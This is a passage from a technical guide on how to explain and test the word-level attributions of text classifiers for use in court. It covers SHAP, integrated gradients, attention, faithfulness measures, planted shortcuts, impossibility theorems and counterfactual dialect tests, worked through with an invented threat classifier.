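"Sleeps" now adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value drops from 0.525 to 0.225. The value for "tonight" rises from 0.325 to 0.475, making it the more important word, although the message, the classifier and the score of 0.90 are the same. One-at-a-time removal also reverses the ranking and gives 0.30 for "sleeps" and 0.55 for "tonight". The interaction shrinks from 0.55 to 0.15.

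Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion compares the message with shorter ones that lack the word, while masking compares it with a message of the same length in which an unknown word fills the gap. In this example, the classifier already scores a message saying that "he" will do something "tonight" as suspicious, so revealing that the hidden word is "sleeps" adds little to the score. Neither comparison uses entirely natural text, since few people would write "he tonight" and real messages don't contain mask tokens. Replacing "sleeps" with an ordinary verb such as "eats" would give a third set of numbers.

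An attribution method compares the text with a neutral input, called the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that attributions ought to change with the baseline. They fault analysts who don't state the baseline or who present one set of results as the only correct one. In court, two experts using different baselines could both testify truthfully, one that "sleeps" contributed most to the score and the other that "tonight" did. Counsel would have to ask each expert which baseline they used.

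### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods work on the numbers in each token's vector. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results for the token:

$$a_i = \sum_k x_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give attributions for all the tokens at once. This takes very little computation, but the analyst needs the model's weights, which the vendor of a commercial system may refuse to provide.

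A simplified formula for the invented classifier shows what the method measures. Let *s* and *t* run from 0, when "sleeps" or "tonight" is absent, to 1, when it is present:

$$F = 0.05 + 0.25s + 0.05t + 0.55st$$

This reproduces all four deletion scores. At the full message, the gradient is 0.80 for *s* and 0.60 for *t*, which again matches one-at-a-time removal.

The output of a real classifier, however, flattens out as it approaches its maximum. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function $1 - e^{-5x}$. Raising *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. Gradient times input would therefore give *x* a score of only 0.034, even though *x* caused the entire increase.

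Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the simplified classifier, the gradient for "sleeps" rises steadily from 0.25 at the baseline to 0.80 at the full message, so its average is 0.525. "Tonight" gets 0.325. Attributions from this method always add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's. In practice, software approximates the average from points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough. They advise developers to check the sum and add more points if it is wrong.

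Integrated gradients match the Shapley values here because the formula is simple. The two methods differ for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero, integrated gradients assign the entire output to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues write that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective". They also acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

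For text, they recommend a baseline in which every number in every token's vector is zero. They admit that this is not a valid input, since no word has such a vector, and the points along the line aren't words either. They defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Using another baseline can change the result drastically. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching between a zero baseline and an average baseline reversed the sign of most features, and so reversed whether they counted for or against the result.

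### Attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so displaying them takes almost no extra computation. An analyst with access to the model's internals could show how much the opening marker, whose vector produces the final score, draws on each word. But standard BERT computes 144 sets of weights for each text, so the analyst must choose one or find a way to combine them. The weights are also never negative, so a word that lowers the score can still receive a lot of attention.

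*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested attention mostly on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained a classification, it should rank the words in much the same order as other measures of importance. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, average agreement with gradients was between 0.35 and 0.47 on most of the classification tasks, and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In much simpler models that did not mix information between words, average agreement was between 0.65 and 0.81.

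They also reasoned that different attention weights should lead to a different classification. Holding the rest of the model fixed, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was a task in which a few words in a patient's notes strongly indicated diabetes. In that task, changing the weights did change the output.

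Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The average film review in the data had 179 tokens, which left many ways to set alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to give the same outputs as the originals with different attention. They succeeded, though the attention differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace had reported.

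Their best evidence in favour of attention came from a simple model that processed each word separately and used attention weights from elsewhere to set how much each word counted. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.75 on a standard accuracy measure with the original model's weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to have different attention, and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. On two news tasks, however, models with equal weights did almost as well as models that learned their own weights, so attention could explain little there.

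Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". Their position is closer to Jain and Wallace's than the two papers' titles suggest, since both pairs found that models can reach the same output with different attention. Neither paper would support an expert who told a court that the highlighted words were the reason for a classification. Sarpong and Commey consider the debate unsettled but describe attention as at best a partial attribution. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading because each word's vector already contained information from other words. Transformers probably make this problem worse, since in BERT that mixing happens 12 times.

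Serrano and Smith found that attention combined with its gradient was better than attention alone at predicting which words mattered, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Contrast-CAT* (2025) presents a method based on the model's internal vectors and reports that it did better than attention-based methods on Llama-2, a large language model.

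### Finding the passage in a long legal document

Lawyers reviewing long documents usually want to know which passage to read, and a heat map of single words is a poor guide. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, adapted the removal method to this task. They cut each document into overlapping passages of 50, 100 or 200 words and scored every passage in three ways:

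- by running the classifier on the passage alone,
- by removing the passage and measuring the proportional fall in the document's score, and
- by adding up the weights of important keywords in the passage.

Their classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and uses no neural network. But the first two procedures need only scores, so they also work with a transformer.

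The test used documents from a real legal matter in which lawyers had marked the relevant passage. Among the relevant documents that the classifier found, the top-scoring 50-word passage matched the lawyer's choice 33% of the time, and one of the top five did 67% of the time. With 200-word passages, the figures were 54% and 87%. A document had only ten 200-word passages on average, so the top five would cover more than half of it, which makes the 87% less impressive.

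Scoring each passage on its own worked slightly better than removing it from the document. Mahoney and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some documents contain several relevant passages, so the score can stay high when one is removed. The keyword method did worst, agreeing with lawyers on 16% of top 50-word passages, even though a logistic regression computes its score from the word weights. This may be because the researchers used only 100 of 20,000 keywords. In any case, agreement with lawyers measures how plausible a passage is as an explanation, not how faithfully it reflects the basis of the score.

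Passage scores can also reveal documents that the classifier missed. In public emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, a classifier for messages about protecting manatees gave one email chain 34.82 out of 100, below the threshold of 50. One passage in the chain scored 86.95 on its own, and the rest scored 2.92. A long discussion of administrative matters had lowered the chain's overall score.

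In a later paper, *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023) trained a second classifier on the passages that the first had scored highest. In three legal matters, it was better than the first at finding relevant passages. This helps a lawyer who wants to read less, but the second classifier may choose a passage that had little to do with the first one's decision. To explain that decision, someone still has to run the first classifier with and without the passage.

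A newer method, described by Parola, Jahromi and colleagues in *Explaining Transformers Through Similarity Difference and Uniqueness Masks*, adapts an image-recognition technique to transformers. It compares each token's final vector with that of the opening marker and uses the similarities to build a series of masks. The first mask keeps only the most similar token, and later masks keep more. The model then classifies each masked text. The heat map is an average of the masks, with more weight on those that preserve the original prediction and those whose predictions differ from the others.

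The researchers tested the method on Canadian refugee decisions, using BERT and RoBERTa. The documents were too long for either model, so each classifier received a single paragraph. BERT identified the outcome correctly 98% of the time from the last paragraph and 87% from the first, presumably because decisions tend to state their outcome at the end. A heat map of the last paragraph may show how BERT recognised that a claim had failed, but not why the tribunal rejected it if the reasons are in a paragraph that BERT never received.

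For BERT and the last paragraph, Parola and colleagues' method gave an average highlighting of 0.65 on text that people had marked as relevant and 0.36 on other text. SHAP gave 0.39 and 0.002. Parola and colleagues prefer their method because it highlights whole phrases, as people do, whereas SHAP picks out scattered words. But their method also highlights a lot of irrelevant text, and the comparison with human markings again tests only plausibility.

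### What to report beside highlighted text

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. For an examiner, the minimum is the method, the baseline, the number of samples or steps, the random seed and the exact version of the model. Without these, another expert can't reproduce the highlighting or tell which comparison it represents. The remaining settings depend on the method:

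| Method | Access needed | Runs for a 300-token text | Other choices to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | Scores | 301 | Size of the removed unit |
| LIME | Scores | One per sample, often thousands | Kernel width, number of words, quality of fit |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores | At least one per sampled combination | How combinations were sampled |
| Gradient times input | Model weights | One forward and one backward | Whether it explains the score or *z* |
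| Integrated gradients | Model weights | Usually 20 to 300, forward and backward | Path from the baseline |
| Attention | Internal values | One | Layers and how they were combined |

The report should also explain how the software turned numbers into colours. A map that ignores the sign of the attributions, for example, shows a word that lowered the score in the same colour as one that raised it. Separate tests are still needed to check whether the attributions match what the model computed.

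For the invented message, an adequate note might read: "These are SHAP values for the 0-to-1 score from classifier version 2.1. I kept 'He' fixed and deleted missing words. The baseline score was 0.05. I scored all four combinations, so there was no sampling and no seed. The value for 'sleeps' was 0.525, the value for 'tonight' was 0.325, and the interaction was 0.55." If the examiner also tried masking, the note should include those results, because they rank the two words in the opposite order.

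## Checking whether word scores match the model

An examiner can test a set of word scores with five checks, in this order:

| Check | What the examiner needs | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with a new random seed | Whatever the method needed the first time | The top words change |
| Use a second method | Scores, and weights for some methods | The two methods pick different words |
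| Randomise the model's weights | The weights | The highlighting hardly changes |
| Delete the highlighted words, then keep only those words | Scores | The score survives the deletion, or collapses when only those words remain |
| Plant a known shortcut | The training data and the means to retrain | The planted word is not near the top |

### Repeating with a new seed

If a second run of LIME or Kernel SHAP on the same model gives different top words, the random sample of altered texts was too small, and the examiner should enlarge it until the top words stop changing. Integrated gradients uses no sampling, so it gives the same numbers every time, but this consistency is not evidence that the numbers are right.

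Someone with the training data can also retrain the classifier with a different random seed. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of BERT-type classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. For texts that both classifiers in a pair labelled the same way, they listed the highest-scoring quarter of tokens from each and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list. Two lists of ten tokens with seven in common would score 7/13, or 54%. Across four models and four datasets, the overlap averaged 68% for simple gradients, 65% for SHAP and 56% for integrated gradients.

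Equally accurate models may rely on different words, so a low overlap does not prove that the method is at fault. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, ruled out randomness in the method as a cause by using one that has none. It passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, until every token has a share. They fine-tuned 200 models for each task and compared the models that had equivalent accuracy.

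In one artificial task, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James". The explanations from 100 models were almost identical and highlighted the name. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, which no longer had an identifying word to highlight, the correlation between one model's explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7.

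Threat classifiers probably have the same asymmetry. A message counts as harmless mainly because it contains no threat, so a heat map for a message that scored 0.05 may be less stable than one for a flagged message. This would make it harder to find out why a classifier missed a real threat.

### Comparing methods

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of the same BERT model's output for one sentence from a film review. The name "eastwood" gets the highest score from one gradient method, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling score from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model's output depended on names in the review could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method used.

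Such conflicts are common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered them. They also compared six methods on a news classifier, an LSTM rather than a transformer. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words held the same position in both lists. This measure is strict, because two lists can contain the same 11 words and still match at no position. Ignoring order, plain gradients and gradient times input, one of the better-matched pairs, shared only 61% of their top words.

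In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations of a reoffending prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two scoring methods can legitimately disagree when they make different comparisons, which is why deletion and masking ranked the words of the invented message "he sleeps tonight" in opposite orders. An examiner should make sure the methods use the same baseline before treating a conflict between them as a failure.

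Agreement between explanation methods is limited evidence that their word scores match the model. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline performed exactly like gradient times input, so a report that cites both has in effect cited one method twice. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods with the effects of directly changing features inside a model, and found that the methods' agreement with one another did not track their agreement with those effects. Developers can also train a model to produce agreement, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which makes consensus between explanation methods one of the goals of training.

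### Randomising the weights

If word scores reflect what a classifier has learned, they should change when someone erases the learning. Zafar and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the final layers with random ones, left the encoder below them alone, and measured the overlap again:

| Method | Overlap with another trained copy | Overlap with the randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 68% | 69% |
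| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The trained classifier's gradient maps were as similar to those of a model with random final layers as to those of a trained copy. SHAP distinguished the two models far better on average, but not in every case. For RoBERTa on film reviews, SHAP's overlap was 85% with the randomised model and only 50% with the trained copy.

This check is milder than full randomisation because the encoder kept all its training and may still have emphasised words that matter for the task. Even so, after a failure the examiner cannot tell whether "sleeps" stands out because of what the final layers learned about threats or because of how the encoder treats verbs in general.

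Scoring larger units may help. In *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP scores for whole sentences separated trained from randomised models better than token scores did in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions involved RoBERTa.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used measures of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let $m(x)$ be the score of the full text and *r* the words that an explanation selects. Then

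$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the selected words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered ought to lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone ought to nearly reproduce it.

Suppose an explanation of the invented message selects only "sleeps", and "he" again stays in place. Deleting "sleeps" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.80, which is good. Keeping "sleeps" and deleting "tonight" gives 0.30, so sufficiency is 0.60, which is poor. One result is good and the other poor because "sleeps" is necessary for the high score but produces it only in combination with "tonight".

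The results also depend on what takes the place of a missing word:

| Selected words | Comprehensiveness, deleted | Sufficiency, deleted | Comprehensiveness, masked | Sufficiency, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleeps" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| "Tonight" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

On both measures, "sleeps" is the better explanation when the examiner deletes words, but "tonight" is better when the examiner masks them. Testing word scores by deletion is therefore partly circular if the examiner also computed them by deletion.

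For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They also report results for random scores, because the measures have no natural pass mark. On film reviews, with a BERT-based model, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the passages people had marked, but removing its top words had the least effect of the three methods.

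In a deletion test, Zafar and colleagues removed tokens, most important first, and counted how many removals it took to change the predicted label. Every scoring method needed fewer removals than random scores did, even on models with randomised final layers. A good result on the test can therefore reflect something other than what the classifier learned about its task. An examiner needs another reference besides random scores, and Zafar and colleagues recommend running the same test on an untrained model.

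Long texts often repeat their evidence, so the two measures can disagree. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much larger transformer than BERT. For film reviews, masking the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest gave a score of 81 (lower is better), while keeping only those tokens gave 92 (higher is better). Both the selected words and the rest of the review were enough to show the reviewer's opinion. The paper's own new method scored best overall, which is common in papers that introduce a method.

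Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepFaith* that different measures of faithfulness often rank explanations differently. They list ten in common use, so a party has plenty of choice about which one to report. Whoever builds a model can manipulate its explanations, and faithfulness scores can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65 on a medical dataset, while the classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of performance, stayed at 58.2.

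### Texts unlike the training data

Deletion tests can produce texts unlike any used in fine-tuning, such as "he tonight" or a long judgment reduced to its top five words, so the classifier's scores for them may be erratic. When the score falls after a deletion, the examiner cannot be sure whether the cause was the loss of that word or the unnatural text that remained.

One fix is to replace the removed word with something more familiar to the model. BERT has a token for words outside its vocabulary, and Bastings and colleagues found that LIME nearly always worked better on BERT with this unknown-word token than with the mask token. Deleting words was worse on average than using either token. They suggest that the unknown-word token works better because, unlike the mask token, it occurs during fine-tuning. Other researchers substitute random noise or blend the missing part with its surroundings.

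A more thorough fix, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to remove the highlighted words from the data and train a new model on the result, so that texts with missing words are normal input for it. If the new model does much worse, the words carried information needed for the task. But the disputed classifier may still have ignored those words, because the test measures only the data and the new model. Krishna and colleagues also object that, in practice, people often use explanation methods because they cannot access the model, let alone retrain it.

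### Explanation quality and fairness

The ERASER measures lie behind the finding by El Kacemi and colleagues that a penalty against stereotyping made a classifier's explanations less faithful. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on their Strasbourg judgments under four conditions:

- ordinary training,
- training with a penalty that pushed apart the vectors of opposite words for warmth and competence, two qualities around which stereotypes tend to form,
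- the same penalty with the words paired at random, and
- the same penalty with demographic pairs such as "man" and "woman".

Each condition used the same five random seeds. The warmth and competence penalty had these average effects:

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in predicted violations, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in predicted violations, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
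| SHAP sufficiency, top 5% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.170 |

The first three changes are within the normal variation between seeds, but the rise in sufficiency is not. Sufficiency also rose with integrated gradients, while comprehensiveness barely changed. Random pairing had much the same effects, and the demographic pairs did not reduce the gender gap either.

Someone who looked only at the explanations would have concluded that the penalty had an important effect, although the gaps between groups had not changed. Explanation quality therefore cannot replace a fairness test. To find out whether a classifier treats groups differently, a court needs to compare the classifier's results for those groups.

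The study could not show whether explanations would reflect a real improvement in fairness, because none of the penalties made the classifier fairer. The researchers also inferred the groups from keywords, which put 931 of the 1,000 test judgments in the protected group for gender. Their SHAP estimates used only 128 altered copies of each text, and the texts had up to 512 tokens.

The sufficiency figures are oddly similar. Under ordinary training, keeping the top 1% of tokens (about five in a full-length input) gave 0.129, and keeping the top 10% (about 51) gave 0.128. Keeping ten times as many words reproduced the score no better, so the hundreds of mask tokens around them may have influenced the result more than the choice of words did. El Kacemi and colleagues acknowledge that masked texts may produce unreliable scores, and they want future work to use measures that don't rely on masking.

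### Planting a known shortcut

The checks so far lack a correct answer to compare the word scores with. Bastings and colleagues supply one by building a shortcut into the training data:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as one word that determines the label.
2. Copy some training texts, insert made-up tokens, and set each label according to the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
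4. Test both on texts where only the shortcut predicts the label. The first should be almost always right and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Run each explanation method on the first model.
6. Count how often the planted tokens come top.

They tried three shortcuts: a single token, a token that counts only when a second one is present, and a pair of tokens whose order determines the label. These are the results for BERT on short film-review sentences, as the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top:

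| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The zero baseline, which the inventors of integrated gradients recommend for text, missed the single planted token in 71% of cases. The simplest method, which measures only the size of a token's gradient, did best. Because it ignores the gradient's direction, it cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the score. It was also much less reliable on an LSTM, where it found only about half of the planted tokens in most of the two-token tests. Gradient times input did badly on BERT but found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM.

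Zafar and colleagues also used the size of the gradient as their measure for simple gradients, and it failed to distinguish trained classifiers from randomised ones, so a method can pass one check and fail another. A planted token that fully determines the label is a much easier target than the ordinary words of a real message. Success here shows that a method can find a strong, simple cue in this kind of model, but not that the heat map of "he sleeps tonight" is right. The test also uses a new model, trained with the planted shortcut, rather than the one that produced the disputed score.

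### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Examiners who plant a shortcut themselves know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when examiners don't know. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and photographs of dogs, making some of them rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

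When the researchers examined images that contained the tag, attribution methods usually highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for models that did not use it. The methods performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. When the images contained no trace of the shortcut, the explanations did not clearly show that the model was defective.

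A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, found similar results. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with explanations in most groups, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. Those who had not been warned about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the defective models with any of the explanation methods. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method that tests for a named concept clearly rejected them. People who saw a heat map gave the defective models a median rating of 3 whether or not they had been warned.

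These experiments used only images, and even for images the conclusion is not settled. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of measuring success and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Text adds another difficulty, because a heat map can only colour words that are present. If the invented classifier flags any message shorter than five words, the heat map cannot show that length was the reason. Missing words cause a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, attribution did much better than chance at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted, but could not locate what they had deleted.

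### What the impossibility theorems exclude

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, have a limit that better settings cannot remove. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the text's score and the average score of the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature's value depends only on that feature's own effect.

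The theorem concerns how the score would change if one feature changed. Suppose a classifier looks only at the length of a message. It scores the baseline, a 20-word message, at 0.10 and a three-word message at 0.90. Any complete method must attribute the 0.80 difference to length. Suppose also that one version of this classifier scores a four-word message at 0.85 and another scores it at 0.95. Adding a word to the three-word message lowers the score in the first version and raises it in the second, but the attribution is 0.80 in both.

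The general proof works in a similar way. It fixes how the model behaves near the text and then adjusts the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. Anyone who uses the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour then faces this limit:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one kind of behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising the other kind when the model has that instead. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

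The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, either continuously or in more than a few steps, and the baseline must extend beyond that range. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the text and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy the second assumption. The first matters more for text, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values. The theorem therefore does not directly cover SHAP values based on deletion. It fits integrated gradients better, since they treat each token's vector as continuous.

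A simpler version of the problem arises with deletion. The two invented classifiers have the same Shapley values, 0.525 and 0.325, but deleting "sleeps" lowers the score by 0.80 in one and by 0.525 in the other.

Some attributions are still useful despite the theorem. SHAP values still correctly account for how a score differs from its baseline. The theorem describes the worst case across all possible models, so someone who knows more about a particular model may do better. Most methods describe linear models correctly, and ordinary gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, but none of text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of them, while gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables.

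*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features tend to occur together, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" now means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose that "sleeps" and "tonight" nearly always appeared together in the training messages. Two training runs might then produce one classifier that relies on "sleeps" and another that relies on "tonight". A single ranking for both classifiers would be wrong about one of them unless it left the two words tied.

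Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model repeatedly. Suppose the score can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in a feature. If the feature varies over a range δ and a change of ε in the score would matter, *n* random queries detect such a change with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

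and never report one that isn't there. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when features vary together, and ten of them need about 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%. A three-word message has far fewer sensible variations than that, and an examiner can often try all the ones that matter to the case.

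## Editing the text to test a suspected reason

A party to a dispute often suspects a particular reason for a classification. The defence may say that the classifier flags a dialect, or that it reacted to a nickname rather than a threat. An examiner can test such a claim by changing only the suspected feature and running the classifier again. Researchers call this change a counterfactual edit, and the two versions of the text a minimal pair.

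Suppose a classifier gives the message "Ghost sleeps tonight" a threat score of 0.92. Replacing the nickname with an ordinary name keeps the threat, so the score should stay high. Replacing "sleeps" with "eats" removes the threat, so the score should fall. If "Mark sleeps tonight" scores 0.20 and "Ghost eats tonight" scores 0.88, the score depends far more on the nickname than on the threat. The examiner needs to test many messages and several nicknames to find out whether this is generally true of the classifier.

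### Planning the test

1. State the suspicion so that the results could contradict it. "The classifier is biased" is too vague. "The classifier flags harmless messages more often when they contain dialect spelling" could turn out to be false.
2. Fix the edit, the outcome measure, the number of pairs and the statistical test in advance.
3. Write natural pairs without looking at the model's scores.
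4. Ask people who know the language to confirm that both versions have the same true label.
5. Run both versions through the exact model version, threshold and surrounding software that produced the disputed result.
6. Report every pair, including those that went the other way.

The third step guards against the common mistake of trying edits until the score jumps, which yields one striking example but doesn't measure how often such jumps happen. Real messages are the best starting point. For a study of dialect, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used 260 real tweets in African American English, each with a standard version that people had checked. A language model wrote further versions in two Nigerian varieties of English. Native speakers approved these, but the paper acknowledges that they reflect what the model has learned about those varieties.

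In the fourth step, the choice of checkers can change the result. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), only African American annotators fluent in the dialect decided which emotions were present in dialect-heavy tweets. Among tweets labelled as containing no anger, a popular BERT-based model wrongly detected it in 60% of the dialect-heavy ones and 25% of the others. The better models in the study agreed more about anger with outsiders than with dialect speakers, so a panel of outsiders might have missed some of the errors. The study compared different tweets rather than two versions of the same tweet, so differences in subject matter may explain part of the gap.

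The fifth step covers how the tool presents texts to the model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate matching tweets separately and then together, and the models showed more dialect bias when they rated the tweets together. If a police tool scores messages one at a time, the test should too.

### An invented test of dialect spelling

Earlier research makes the dialect allegation plausible. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets all predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English. Some of the bias may come from the training labels, since annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

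Suppose the defence takes 200 everyday messages and writes each in two versions that differ only in dialect spelling, such as "that" and "dat". Speakers of the dialect confirm that every message is harmless in both versions. The invented classifier, with a threshold of 0.80, gives these results:

| | Dialect version flagged | Dialect version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version flagged | 20 | 6 |
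| Standard version not flagged | 24 | 150 |

Changing the messages to dialect spelling causes the classifier to flag 24 it had not flagged before and to stop flagging 6. This raises the false-alarm rate from 13% (26 of 200) to 22% (44 of 200).

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 30 pairs that changed. If dialect spelling had no systematic effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction. With *b* messages becoming flagged and *c* becoming unflagged, the statistic is

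$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-6)^2}{30} = 10.8$$

If there were no systematic effect, a value at least this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests (*p* about 0.001). The estimated effect is nine extra flags per hundred messages, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly four to fourteen. The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, so 200 variations on ten sentences would be much weaker evidence.

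A small test can easily miss an effect of this size. With 40 pairs and similar rates, about five messages would become flagged and one would become unflagged. An exact version of the test gives a *p* of about 0.22 for that result, which most people would treat as no evidence of an effect. A vendor that tested 40 pairs and found "no significant difference" would therefore not have shown that its classifier is free of the effect.

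The 200 pairs show that dialect spelling raises the chance of a flag, on average, for messages like these, but not that it caused the flag on the defendant's message. Of the 44 dialect messages that the classifier flagged, 24 would not have been flagged in standard spelling and 20 still would have been, and the totals do not show which group his message belongs to. The result does not help the sender of "he sleeps tonight", because his message contains no dialect spelling.

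If a defendant wrote "dat boy sleeps tonight", the examiner should also test that message in standard spelling. The test can't establish whether he was planning a murder, but it can show whether the flag depended on his spelling. If the score falls from 0.93 to 0.88, the classifier would still have flagged the message. If it falls to 0.70, the spelling made the difference between a flag and no flag.

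### Control edits

Almost any edit can change a model's output. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. In the invented dialect test, the 15% of pairs that changed might also reflect only a general sensitivity to edits, so the evidence for the allegation is the split of 24 to 6.

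Even a lopsided split can have another cause, because one edit changes several things at once. "Dat" is both a dialect spelling and an unusual one, and the model may cut it into different tokens from "that". Replacing "I'm going to" with "Imma" turns three words into one. If the classifier has learned to flag short messages, a test with many such edits would make an effect of length look like an effect of dialect.

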